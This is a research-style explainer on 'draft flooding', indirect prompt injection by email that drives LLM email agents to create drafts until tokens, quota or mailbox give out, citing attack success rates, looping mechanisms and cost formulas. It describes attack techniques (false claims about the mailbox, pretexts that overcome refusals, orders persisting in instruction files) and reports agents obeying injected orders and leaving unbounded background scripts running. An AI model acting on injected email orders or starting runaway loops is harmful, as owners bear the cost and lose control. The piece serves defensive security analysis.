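# Draft flooding: attacks that make LLM email agents write drafts until tokens or mailbox give out

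## How an email agent works and how its use is billed

An email agent is a language model connected to a mailbox through tools that search, read, draft, send or delete messages. People use one to get through their mail faster. Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Email*, described setups he had been hearing about, in which the model reads all incoming mail, decides what to ignore, writes some replies for the owner to approve and sends others without approval. Draft flooding is an attack on such an agent. Someone emails the owner a message containing instructions, the model treats them as part of its job, and the agent creates far more drafts than the owner's task needs. The owner pays for the computing and has to clear up the drafts folder. The attacker doesn't need to break into the account, because the agent creates the unwanted drafts with its usual tools.

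An email agent setup has three parts. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The agent software connects the model to the outside world, and a developer can write this software from scratch or build on a framework such as LangChain. The email service, such as Gmail or Outlook, stores the messages. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Control at Stake*, a security study of email agents, that the owner must first give the agent software credentials and access tokens for the account. These access tokens work like keys and are different from the tokens used for billing. The software can then act in the mailbox under the owner's name.

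What an agent can do in a mailbox depends on its tools. Wu and colleagues reduce them to four: retrieve an email, search for emails, create a draft, and send a draft. Not every product offers all four. Google runs a Gmail connection for AI agents, built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. It lets an agent search and read mail with the user's permissions, and the actions Google lists for it are creating drafts and labelling messages. Drafting is among the first abilities an email agent gets, probably because it looks harmless.

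### One request, step by step

When the owner types "draft a reply to the latest email", the model can only write a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to fill in. The surrounding software carries out the request, since the model cannot open the mailbox itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The only information the model gets about a tool is its description and the result the software returns.

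The request now goes round the agent loop, the cycle in which the model chooses an action, the software performs it, and the result goes back to the model:

1. The software sends the model its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the owner's request. The model answers with a call to the search tool, for the newest message in the inbox.
2. The software runs the search and returns a sender, a subject line and a message ID. The model answers with a call to the retrieval tool for that ID.
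3. The software fetches the email and passes its text to the model. Only now does the model have something to reply to. It composes the reply and puts it into a call to the draft tool, along with the recipient and the subject.
4. The software has the email service store the draft, and reports the draft's ID. The model answers with a sentence telling the owner that the draft is ready. This answer contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

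Some agents save a round by fetching the newest email in one step, but they otherwise follow the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the cycle repeats until the model produces a response without a tool call, so the model's own output determines when the job ends. Anthropic's kit for building agents doesn't limit the number of rounds unless the developer sets a limit, called a step cap.

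### What the software stores when it stores a draft

A draft is a stored, unsent message. In Gmail, according to Google's *Create and send draft emails*, it carries the system label DRAFT and sits in a container with a fixed ID. Software can replace the message in the container but cannot edit it. When someone sends the draft, Gmail deletes it and creates a new message with the label SENT. A draft that nobody sends stays in the folder until somebody deletes it, and because it reaches no recipient, nobody will write back to question it.

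Each draft normally takes one tool call. The draft tool in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* takes the recipients, a subject and a body, creates one new draft, and returns only that draft's ID. An agent that calls it again to fix a typo therefore leaves two drafts. A hundred drafts take a hundred calls, but not necessarily a hundred rounds of the loop, because a model can put several tool calls into one answer and the software runs them all before returning the results.

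### Tokens, and why the model reads everything again

Language models process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is about four characters or three quarters of a word. Names and punctuation can raise the count. In OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, the sentence "ChatGPT is great!" takes six tokens, including three for the name and one for the exclamation mark.

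Input tokens are those the software sends to the model. Output tokens are those the model generates, including its tool calls, which are also text. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. These count as output even if the owner never sees them.

The context is all the text the model reads at one step: its instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request, emails and earlier tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's newest models. By the rule of thumb, that is about 750,000 words, far more than an ordinary email task will fill.

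The model keeps no memory between steps. To write a sensible reply in step 3 above, it needs the owner's request, the standing instructions and the email together in its input, so the agent software usually supplies them each time. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's programming interface is stateless by default, so the software sends the full history with every request, adding the model's last answer and the newest tool result at the end. An exception, now in beta, is message threads, where Anthropic's servers keep the conversation for a short while and the software sends only what is new, though the model still needs the earlier text.

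These invented but plausible numbers illustrate the effect on the token count. The instructions, tool descriptions and request together take 2,000 tokens, the search result takes 100, the email takes 400 (about 300 words), and the draft's ID and the formatting around it take 50.

| Step | What the model writes | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search call | 2,000 | 50 |
| 2 | Retrieval call | 2,150 | 50 |
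| 3 | Draft call, with the reply in it | 2,600 | 200 |
| 4 | Closing sentence | 2,850 | 50 |
| Total | | 9,600 | 350 |

The whole exchange is 2,900 tokens long when written out once. The input total is more than three times that because the model processed the same opening 2,000 tokens four times. The input also grows with every step, which has little effect over four steps but a large one over four hundred.

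### Two ways of paying

Developers who build an agent on a provider's interface mostly pay per token, with separate prices for input and output. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, the request in the table costs about 4.5 cents, with 3.8 cents for the input and 0.7 cents for the output. The same request would cost about a tenth of a cent with Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model on the list.

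Both figures are rough. Reasoning tokens would raise them, and prompt caching would lower them. With caching, the provider stores the repeated opening of the context and charges much less for reading it again, on Opus 5.5 only a twentieth of the normal input price. Storing it costs somewhat more than the normal price. The provider bills tool descriptions, calls and results as ordinary tokens.

Subscribers instead pay a fixed fee for a quota. Most of Anthropic's paid plans have two limits, one that resets every five hours and one that resets every week, and use of all its apps counts towards the same allowance. Long conversations use up the allowance faster, as do tools and connectors, which Anthropic calls "token-intensive". A customer who reaches a limit can wait for the reset or move to a bigger plan.

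How a runaway agent affects its owner depends on the billing. An owner who pays per token gets a larger bill, and the agent keeps running. A subscriber pays the same fee, but once the agent uses up the quota, it stops working along with everything else that draws on that quota, perhaps for a few hours or perhaps until the following week.

One account can also combine the two billing models. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers can turn on credits that take over when their quota runs out. They then pay the standard per-token rates until they reach a monthly spend limit or use up a prepaid balance. But if they set the spend limit to "unlimited" and have the balance top up automatically, the subscription no longer caps the cost.

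### How an email can pass for an order

An email agent can act on what an email says, whereas a conventional mail program only displays the text. The agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the owner's request and the body of the email as text in one context, and has to work out from that text which parts to obey. Wu and colleagues attribute the agent's vulnerability to this shared form, which makes it hard for models to tell instructions apart from the data they are supposed to process.

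Indirect prompt injection exploits that. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, instead of talking to the model directly. Wu and colleagues note that much earlier work on prompt injection assumed an attacker who could type into the user's own prompt. An outsider cannot do that to someone else's email agent, so they have to send the instructions by email and wait for the agent to read them.

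This can happen without the owner doing anything careless. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, has a test in which the user asks OpenClaw, an agent program, to check the five most recent emails and reply. OpenClaw fetches them, and the attacker's email enters the context as a tool result along with the rest.

Agent software marks where text came from. In Anthropic's format, a fetched email arrives in a block labelled as a tool result, and OpenClaw uses a similar label. This helps, but it does not prevent the model from acting on instructions in the email, and how reliably the label affects a given model's behavior has to be tested by experiment. A blanket rule to ignore every request in an email would not work either, because the owner wants the agent to handle many of them, including instructions from strangers such as "Please confirm Thursday".

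At every step, the model decides what to do next based on four things: the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the agent's role and limits; the user instruction, written by the owner; the available tools and their descriptions, which come from the developer or the email service; and the mailbox content. Of these, a stranger can write only to the mailbox. In the attack that Wu and colleagues study, the attacker needs to know the victim's email address but nothing else about the agent.

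An attacker who emails the agent cannot give it new tools, so the tools it already has limit the damage. Draft flooding requires only an agent that can read mail and create drafts, even if it cannot send anything. Most of the worry about email agents concerns theft. Fowler, borrowing a phrase from the programmer Simon Willison, warns of a "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, sensitive information and a channel to the outside. Removing the outside channel is the obvious remedy, but it does not prevent draft flooding. Because the software resends the history at each step, the model normally rereads the attacker's email each time it decides what to do next.

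## How often email agents carry out the injected order

Nearly all the published figures on draft flooding come from Wu and colleagues, who tested email agents in two rounds. They reported the first in *Control at Stake* (2025) and the second in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2026), a rewrite of the same paper. Both rounds measure an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that meet the team's criterion for success. For attacks aimed at drafts, that criterion rose from one draft in 2025 to ten in 2026.

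### The 2025 tests

For the first round, the team built an email agent on each of four frameworks that came with email tools (LangChain, LlamaIndex, Griptape and aiwaves-cn/agents). They ran each agent with 12 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, all since surpassed by newer models. They used two new Gmail accounts, one for the victim and one for the attacker. DeepSeek-R1, one of the 12 models, wrote many variations of the attack email, because wording that works on one model can fail on another.

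Each model-framework pair received 40 attack emails, ten for each of four actions: giving the owner a false account of an email, searching the mailbox, creating a draft, and sending an email. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,271 (66.20%) succeeded.

Agents followed the injected order to create a draft in 298 of 480 trials, or 62%. They followed orders to search (70%) or give a false account (78%) more often, and orders to send (55%) less often, as some models stopped to ask the owner for confirmation before sending. Draft results varied little by framework, with 73 to 77 successes in 120 trials on each, but varied more by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash created the draft in 17 of 40 trials, while GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each did so in 31 of 40.

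An agent that wrote one unwanted draft and then stopped counted as a successful attack, although its owner could have deleted the draft in a few seconds. The 62% therefore measures how often a stranger's email could get models from early 2025 or earlier to use the draft tool at all.

### The 2026 tests

The second round tested six newer models from six vendors on the same four frameworks. The team defined four scenarios: stealing private data, sending phishing emails, giving the owner false information, and "email service pollution", which includes draft flooding. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, five times on each framework, for a total of 480 trials. A pollution attack succeeded if the agent created at least ten new drafts or deleted the emails the attacker targeted.

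The attack emails succeeded in 85 of the 120 pollution trials (70.83%; 95% confidence interval, 62.16–78.22%). The successful emails made false claims about the mailbox's condition.

| Model | Pollution scenario (of 20) | All four scenarios (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16 | 68 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16 | 66 |
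| Total | 85 | 353 |

Twenty trials per model are too few to rank the models on pollution. The team's interval formula gives about 39 to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58 to 92% for DeepSeek V3.2, which overlap widely. Over all 80 trials per model, the success rates are 57.5% and 85%, and the intervals no longer overlap. The framework again made little difference, with 20 to 23 successes out of 30 on each.

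Even these ranges are probably too narrow. Wu and colleagues note that their intervals don't account for clustering among trials that use the same attack email or closely related ones. If one email is very effective, it raises the result in every trial that uses it, so 120 such trials provide less information than 120 independent ones.

The team also tried attacks from earlier research on the same agents. In the pollution scenario, these succeeded in 1.67 to 29.17% of trials (2 to 35 out of 120). Some used fixed templates that openly tell the agent to drop its task and do something else. Across all four scenarios, the templates succeeded in only 4.58 to 8.13% of trials. Three other attacks, GCG, PAIR and TAP, search automatically for wording that works. The team ran that search on older open models, then sent the resulting emails unchanged to the six target models. This put the three methods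 at a disadvantage, since a real attacker might be able to adjust an email after each failure.

With the same agents and success test, the number of successes ranged from 2 to 85 depending on the email. When the team sent versions of their own emails without the false claims, only 19 of 120 pollution trials succeeded. The 70.83% rate is what a skilled team achieved with emails designed for the purpose. A careless attacker would do worse, though someone may find an email that does better.

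The models, the emails and the test of success all changed between 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 62% to 71% is not evidence that agents have become easier to exploit. The figures even hint at progress. Two thirds of the 2025 emails worked by trying to override the agent's instructions directly, while the blunt 2026 templates that tried the same thing almost always failed. But those templates came from other researchers' work, so they don't show how the newer models would have handled the 2025 emails.

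### Why 127 attacks failed

Across the four scenarios, 127 of the 480 attacks failed. Wu and colleagues sorted them by what they could observe in each trial:

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| The agent questioned or ignored the false claim | 27 |
| The agent took in the claim but did not accept the action that went with it | 21 |
| The model explicitly refused | 16 |
| The agent asked for confirmation or further authorization | 12 |
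| The agent completed only part of the attack | 16 |
| The agent used the wrong tool or filled in wrong values | 9 |
| The agent's behavior did not meet the scenario's test of success | 14 |
| The agent lacked a tool or permission that the attack needed | 7 |
| The framework produced an error | 5 |

In the 76 trials counted in the first four rows, the agent rejected the attack or at least held back. It openly refused in 16 of all 480 trials, or about 3%, and asked for confirmation in even fewer.

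The remaining 51 failures are less reassuring for an owner. Seven came from missing tools or permissions, which are a real safeguard because a later email cannot supply them. Software errors and wrongly filled-in tool calls are mostly luck and may not recur with the next email. Excluding the five framework errors raises the overall success rate slightly, from 73.5% to 74.3%.

Some of these failures may also have done damage. A trial in which the agent wrote nine unwanted drafts and then stopped would have counted as a failure in the 2026 test but as a success in the 2025 test, which required only one draft. Wu and colleagues do not break the failures down by scenario, so we don't know how many of the 35 failed pollution trials left drafts behind.

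### From ten drafts to a thousand

The 2026 pollution result has a more basic limitation: it counts trials with new drafts and trials with deleted emails together. The appendix reports the pollution successes by model, by framework and with parts of the email removed. Neither the appendix nor the main results separate the two kinds of damage, so the 85 successes could include many floods or only a few.

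The appendix specifies drafts only for GCG, PAIR and TAP, whose goal in the pollution scenario was to create at least ten, with no mention of deletion. Their results are therefore closer to a measurement of drafting alone, but they come from emails that the team had not adapted to the target models. The comparison with the team's own attack is also somewhat uneven, because that attack could succeed through either drafting or deletion.

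Even if all 85 successes had been floods, they wouldn't show that the agent keeps going into a second round of its loop. Ten drafts are few enough that a model could create them all in one round, with ten tool calls in one answer.

Small differences in persistence have a large effect over a long run. Suppose an agent has created ten drafts and has a 0.1% chance of stopping before each further draft. It then has about a 37% chance of reaching 1,000 drafts. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the chance of reaching 1,000 drops to about 0.005%, or one run in 20,000. These two agents would be hard to distinguish in a test that ends at ten drafts. A real agent's chance of stopping may not be constant either, since its context changes with every draft.

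The size of the order may also matter. In the 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues observed that a model may refuse to write a very large number of drafts, such as 10,000, but that a suitable pretext can overcome the refusal. They also present a case study of an order for 1,000 drafts, but it is a single demonstration, and nobody has yet published a success rate for floods of hundreds or thousands of drafts.

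### Tests on real applications

The team built its own agents for the 480 trials. To find out whether finished products were also vulnerable, they searched GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and found 104 candidates. They kept the 63 applications that they could connect to a test mailbox and run through a complete email task. Fifty of the 63 had both an official web presence and a public release history.

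All 63 applications eventually carried out the injected order with each of the six models. This result isn't directly comparable with the 73.54% from the controlled trials, because here the team kept sending emails until one worked and recorded how many it took. With Gmail as the email service, 696 emails produced 378 successes, one for each pairing of an application and a model. That is an average of 1.84 emails per success, or a success rate of about 54% per email. The average was lowest for DeepSeek V3.2, at 1.41, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 2.40. A second set of tests used GPT-5.2 with ten email services and gave nearly the same overall average, 1.89.

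Counting attempts this way is reasonable because a real attacker can also send a second email. However, the team tested only data theft on these applications. They chose it because it takes several steps and because they could check the outcome safely, using invented private data and their own recipient accounts. The results don't show how many unwanted drafts any of the 63 applications would create.

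The 2025 application tests are slightly closer to draft flooding. They covered 22 applications and also measured data theft, but the agent had to put the stolen data in a draft before sending it. The attack eventually succeeded against every combination of application, model and email service tested, after an average of 2.03 emails. An outsider's email could therefore make the agent in those applications use the draft tool at least once.

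Wu and colleagues reported their 2026 findings to the makers of the four frameworks and the 63 applications. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to the paper, these flaws were still unfixed at publication, so the team withheld the numbers and the names of the applications. This protects users of the unpatched software but prevents outsiders from checking which of the 16 entries, if any, concern unwanted drafts.

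### What other teams have found

No other team appears to have repeated the flooding test, but several have measured indirect prompt injection more generally. Their results help show whether rates around 70% are plausible.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) is the closest in setting. It was a public challenge in which participants wrote emails to make a simulated email assistant carry out unauthorized tool calls. Participants could adapt their emails as they went, and the assistant had various defences. An attempt succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorized call, so these results also don't measure repetition.

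*LivePI* tested five models on 50 email cases each and found much lower rates, from 2 to 20%. The attackers' goals included switching off a firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. A model has more reason to refuse those actions than to refuse to write a draft, so the low rates may not carry over to flooding.

Rates were lower still in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 to 8.5% across models. To score, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful and meet conditions for concealing it. A draft flood would probably fail those conditions because the drafts are visible in the drafts folder. The rates also cover every attempt, presumably including many early ones that participants used to learn what worked.

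*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), however, also found high rates for one model in a set of indirect attacks on what appears to be legal work, such as redirecting confidential emails. GPT-5.2 carried out the injected order in 65 to 66% of these attacks, close to the 72.5% that Wu and colleagues measured for the same model over their four scenarios. The results for Anthropic's models differ more. In DTap, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the order in 9.5 to 12.5% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57.5% of Wu and colleagues' trials. These are three different models, so the gap may come from the models or from the emails.

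A low rate doesn't always mean a model resists the attack. In the same tests, the open model OSS-120B carried out the injected order less often than the GPT models because its limited context made it miss some of the injected text.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, found that newer or more capable models were not consistently better at resisting injected orders. GPT-5.4 carried them out in 12.6% of cases, compared with 26.3% for the older GPT-5 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. In the DTap tests, GPT-5.4 carried out injected orders in 58 to 59% of cases, somewhat less often than GPT-5.2. The gap between GPT-5.4's results on the two benchmarks is larger than most of the gaps between models. The average rate in INFUSE was 19.6% when a language model judged the runs and 15.4% when the researchers used fixed rules.

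Newer tests don't necessarily come closer to measuring draft flooding. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan tested the model against injections in 85 tasks taken from coding agents and personal agents. The test was demanding because it used an automated attacker trained on real attack techniques, but every attack had to have a goal that the agent could achieve in one turn. Such a test doesn't show whether a model would still be writing drafts a hundred rounds later.

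## What keeps the drafting going and what ends it

For an agent to write hundreds of drafts, something has to keep it going after each one. This can happen in five ways, which differ in how often the model has to read the attacker's email.

| How the drafting repeats | What carries it forward | When the model reads the email |
|---|---|---|
| One draft call per round | The model decides to make another call | Every round, as part of the context |
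| Several draft calls in one answer | The software works through the calls | Once per batch |
| Retries after an error | The software resends the call, or the model tries again | Once per attempt if the model retries, not at all if the software does |
| A new run | A timer or an incoming message starts the agent again | Again in each run, unless the agent saved the order elsewhere |
| A script | A computer repeats the script's commands | Only before the agent writes the script |

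A flood can combine these. A timer might start a new run, for instance, in which the model writes drafts ten at a time.

### Repetition within a single run

When the model makes one draft call per round, it decides before each draft whether to write another, and its context fills with a record of earlier drafts. That record could help the model notice that something is wrong, but it could also become a pattern that the model continues. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) cites research showing that language models can fall into self-reinforcing repetition. It adds that many newer models no longer do this, but that the problem has reappeared in other forms in models that reason before answering.

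Writing drafts in batches removes most of the points at which the agent decides whether to continue. An agent that makes ten draft calls per response makes only 100 such decisions to reach 1,000 drafts. If it has a 1% chance of stopping at each decision, it has about a 37% chance of getting from ten drafts to 1,000 in batches of ten, but almost no chance if it writes them one at a time.

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to trap agents in repeated actions until they reached their maximum number of rounds. Most tests ran in an emulator, where a language model simulated the tools' responses. Across 144 test cases, agents running on GPT-3.5 failed 15.3% of their tasks without an attack and 59.4% when the researchers inserted a command to repeat actions into the user's request. The failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2.

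The team also built a working Gmail agent that could read, search, draft and send. The order to repeat succeeded in 90% of trials when it was part of the user's request, but in only 20% when it arrived in an email. An order to carry out one particular wrong action succeeded in 60% of trials by email. When one Gmail agent passed the order to another, the order to repeat succeeded in 30% of trials and the order to carry out a particular action in 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent may ignore a vague order to repeat itself but act more readily on a specific and relevant one. An order to write drafts is specific, so draft flooding by email may succeed more than 20% of the time.

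These models are long out of date, and the team didn't measure how long the loops lasted. The team counted an attack as successful if the agent failed its task, and mostly relied on the agent's own assessment of whether it had failed. The results still show why a loop is hard to spot from the instruction alone. When the team asked the model whether an instruction was harmful or broke the rules of use, the model flagged every order to steal data and none of the orders to repeat an action.

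### Retries after an error

A tool call can fail because of a wrong value, a timeout or a fault in the email service. Some software then resends the call automatically. Otherwise the error goes back to the model, which may try again with different values. According to *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), one of the main ways to exhaust an agent's resources is to feed it repeated errors or invalid feedback, so that it keeps retrying and replanning without making progress. Stopping at the first error would prevent this but would also throw away useful work, so the paper proposes a single allowance shared by all recovery attempts, which a new attempt cannot refill.

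Retries usually waste tokens without filling the drafts folder. A retry leaves an extra draft only if the earlier call stored one, for example when the email service created the draft but confirmed it too late. An attacker who can only send emails has little influence over the errors that a draft tool returns.

An attacker who controls a tool can do much more. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), malicious tool servers drew agents into long series of calls while still letting them complete the user's task correctly. The cost per query rose by a factor of up to 658, and the agents generated more than 60,000 tokens. The experiments used an emulator with prepared tool responses, and the attacker had far more control than an email sender has.

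Agents can also get into a loop with no attacker involved. Mandiant, a security company, described one such case in its 2026 report on AI risk, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

That is over four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. An agent that waited for a model's answer before every call would probably be slower, so this one may have made many calls at once, or its software may have repeated them without the model. Help Net Security doesn't report what started or stopped the loop. Creating a draft costs far less than $3.30, so the case is more useful for estimating a runaway agent's speed than the cost of a flood.

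### New runs

After a run ends, another may start without a request from the owner. OpenClaw, the agent program that Shapira and colleagues used, has two mechanisms for this. Its heartbeat starts the agent at fixed intervals, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist. A cron job starts a particular task at a set time. An agent that handles all incoming mail may also start whenever a message arrives.

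The heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, where the attacker's email may still be in the context. A cron job can run in a separate session, where the agent would have to fetch the email again or find the attacker's order stored somewhere else. To test whether a loop carries over through an agent's memory, Zhang and colleagues stored the record of a successful attack there and then gave the agent ten ordinary instructions. It carried out all ten normally.

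OpenClaw makes it easier for an order to carry over from one run to the next, because it loads several instruction files into the context for every run and the agent can edit them. An injected order that gets into one of those files no longer depends on the email. If each heartbeat then triggers a run that stops at 25 drafts, 48 heartbeats a day will add 1,200 drafts to the folder.

Shapira and colleagues did not see their agents do this unprompted. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal unless a person explicitly told them to. But an injected instruction is also explicit, so the agents' tendency to wait for instructions may not protect the owner.

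Automatic email replies could trigger each other long before language models. If two people are on holiday and both mailboxes answer every message automatically, a single email can start an endless exchange. Under RFC 3834, an internet standards document from 2004, an automatic reply should carry a header field named "Auto-Submitted", and a program should not automatically answer a message in which this field has any value other than "no". The exchange then stops after the first automatic reply.

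The rule does little against draft flooding, because an attacker can leave out the label. It also applies to replies that a program sends, not to unsent drafts, which cannot provoke an answer. It is more useful for email agents that send replies without approval, since two of them could otherwise keep answering each other.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar loop, although its agents communicated over Discord, a chat service, rather than email. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. In one test, someone who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation had no natural end because every message was supposed to finish with a question. It lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and during it the agents designed a protocol for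 coordinating agents.

60,000 tokens is very little for nine days. The two agents ran on Kimi K2.5, but even at Claude Opus 5.5's output price, that many tokens would cost only $1.20. A loop that depends on messages or timers can last a long time and still be cheap if the agent does little each time it starts.

### Scripts that repeat without the model

In another looping test, Shapira and colleagues found that an agent may hand the repetition over to ordinary software. The tester asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor the same file for changes, so that each check would create something new to check. Ash wrote two scripts without stopping conditions, one to update the file and one to watch it, then started both in the background and reported that the setup was complete.

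The tester then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it left the existing two running and offered to build a larger version. Flux similarly set up a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely during its nine-day conversation with Ash.

A script that creates drafts would use tokens only while the agent was writing it, so it would fill a mailbox without exhausting the owner's token quota. The script's repetitions would not count toward a step cap, and it could keep running after the agent had stopped. But the script would need more access than draft flooding usually requires, because the agent must be able to run code and the code must have credentials for the mailbox. The agents in the study could run any command on their own virtual machines, but an agent that can only search, read and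 draft cannot start a script.

### What can end a run

Apart from a software failure, a run of the agent loop can end for several reasons:

- The model judges the task done or refuses to continue, and answers without a tool call.
- The loop reaches its step cap.
- The context is full.
- The token budget, quota or prepaid balance runs out.
- The email service rejects further requests because of a rate limit or a lack of storage.
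- A person stops the agent.

The model's own judgement about when to stop is hard to predict. In the simplest looping test by Shapira and colleagues, the tester told the agent Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited longer between checks each time and stopped after about three minutes. In a different test, the agent Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but realised the mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes. An order gives the model a stopping point only if it includes a number, such as 1,000 drafts, and the model must still count correctly.

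The newest models can write many drafts before their context fills up. In the example request earlier, the context held 2,600 tokens when the model began its reply. If every draft call and its result add 250 tokens, it takes almost 4,000 drafts to fill a context of one million tokens. Before the context fills up, OpenClaw gives the agent a chance to save important information and then compresses the context, so the run can continue.

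A rate limit may only pause the drafting. If the email service caps requests per minute, software that waits and retries can resume a minute later. Storage is a firmer limit, but drafts fill it slowly. Shapira and colleagues overloaded an agent's mail server with about ten emails carrying attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each. A short text draft is thousands of times smaller than one of those attachments.

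A person can stop any of these runs but has to notice it first, and may misread what is happening. The looping tests in *Agents of Chaos* followed an incident in which two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly. Their owner panicked and took Flux down, then learned that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The earliest of these limits sets the number of drafts. Take an order for 1,000 drafts and a step cap of 25 rounds, leaving aside the rounds the agent needs to find and read the email:

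| Limit | Drafts allowed at one per round | Drafts allowed at ten per round |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the order | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step cap of 25 rounds | 25 | 250 |
| Context of one million tokens | almost 4,000 | almost 4,000 |
| Drafts created | 25 | 250 |

Under the existing cap on rounds, the agent stops well short of the 1,000 drafts the attacker asked for, so a larger request would make no difference. If the developer raises the cap to 200 rounds, an agent that writes one draft per round creates 200 drafts. An agent that writes ten per round could create 2,000 under that cap, but it stops at 1,000 because it has completed the request.

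### What counts as a step

Developers have to check what a particular framework's limit counts. LangChain's agents run on LangGraph, a library from the same company. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives a default of 25, which LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes as LangGraph's default ceiling. That ceiling counts LangGraph steps, which are not the same as rounds of the agent loop.

In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer called nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50. Another user worked out the answer from the source code of the JavaScript version. Each model call counts as one step, and all the tool calls that follow it count together as one more, so the run had used only about 33 to 35 steps.

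By that count, a limit of 25 allows 12 rounds of drafting, which produce 12 drafts at one per round or 120 at ten per round. If the agent first spends one round searching for the email and another opening it, the totals fall to 10 and 100. Some add-ons also use up steps, which lowers the totals further. At one draft per round, a flood that ended at this default would only just have met the ten-draft criterion in Wu and colleagues' 2026 tests.

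When the run reaches the limit, LangGraph stops it with an error, which according to LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* prevents infinite loops. The drafts remain in the mailbox. By default, the error replaces the agent's normal answer, so the owner may learn that something went wrong but not that the agent created drafts. If the developer has set the software to save its progress, someone can resume the run from the last saved step with a higher limit. An owner who mistakes the error for a technical fault might continue the flood this way.

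LangChain advises developers who reach the limit unexpectedly to look for an infinite loop, but it also explains how to raise the limit for complex tasks. Its example sets the limit to 1,000, which would allow about 500 rounds. That is enough for an agent writing two drafts per round to complete an order for 1,000 drafts. Anthropic's kit has no default limit.

### Limits that start again with each run

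A step cap limits a single run, but drafts accumulate across runs. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues studied the same mismatch in agents that use up a computer's memory and disk space. They distinguish data an agent deletes after answering a request, data it keeps until the session ends, and data it never deletes. One agent they studied allowed only about ten requests per session and limited how long a download could take, but it never deleted the downloaded files, so an attacker could open one session after another until the disk was full.

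The team built a tool, AgentDoS, that finds such flaws automatically. It analyses an agent's source code to find the operations that store data and how long the data stays. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should trigger those operations. AgentDoS runs the requests, revises the ones that come closest to the target or use the most resources, and reports a flaw if the agent stops responding. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents, and 15 of the flaws have CVE numbers. The search took about six hours and $44 worth of tokens per agent.

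None of the 36 flaws involves draft flooding. The attacker in these tests typed requests directly into the agent's web interface, and AgentDoS measured memory and disk use, not tokens or drafts. But an unsent draft, like the downloaded files, remains after the run that created it.

Luo and colleagues also checked 103 storage operations that AgentDoS had not flagged. In one, the attack failed because the conversation could not continue once it reached the model's maximum context length. Another agent did not send its stored history to the model by default, so the history could grow until the computer ran out of memory without filling the context. Drafts can also accumulate beyond the context limit, because a new run can start with an empty context and a fresh step cap while the drafts from earlier runs are still in the folder.

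## What a run of drafts costs in tokens

Later drafts in a run use more tokens than earlier ones because the agent software normally sends the model its whole context at every step, including the drafts the agent has already written. Even if the 1,000th draft is no longer than the first, the model has to process the previous 999 before writing it.

### The formula

Let B be the number of tokens in the context just before the model writes its first draft, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the owner's request and the attacker's email. Let a be the number of tokens that each draft adds, counting both the model's tool call and its result. If the model writes one draft per step, it reads B tokens before the first draft, B + a before the second, and B + (N − 1)a before draft N.

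Over the whole run, the model reads the starting context N times, which makes NB tokens. It also reads the earlier drafts, which add a × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)). The numbers in the brackets have an average of (N − 1)/2 and there are N of them, so they sum to N(N − 1)/2. This gives

**input tokens = NB + aN(N − 1)/2**

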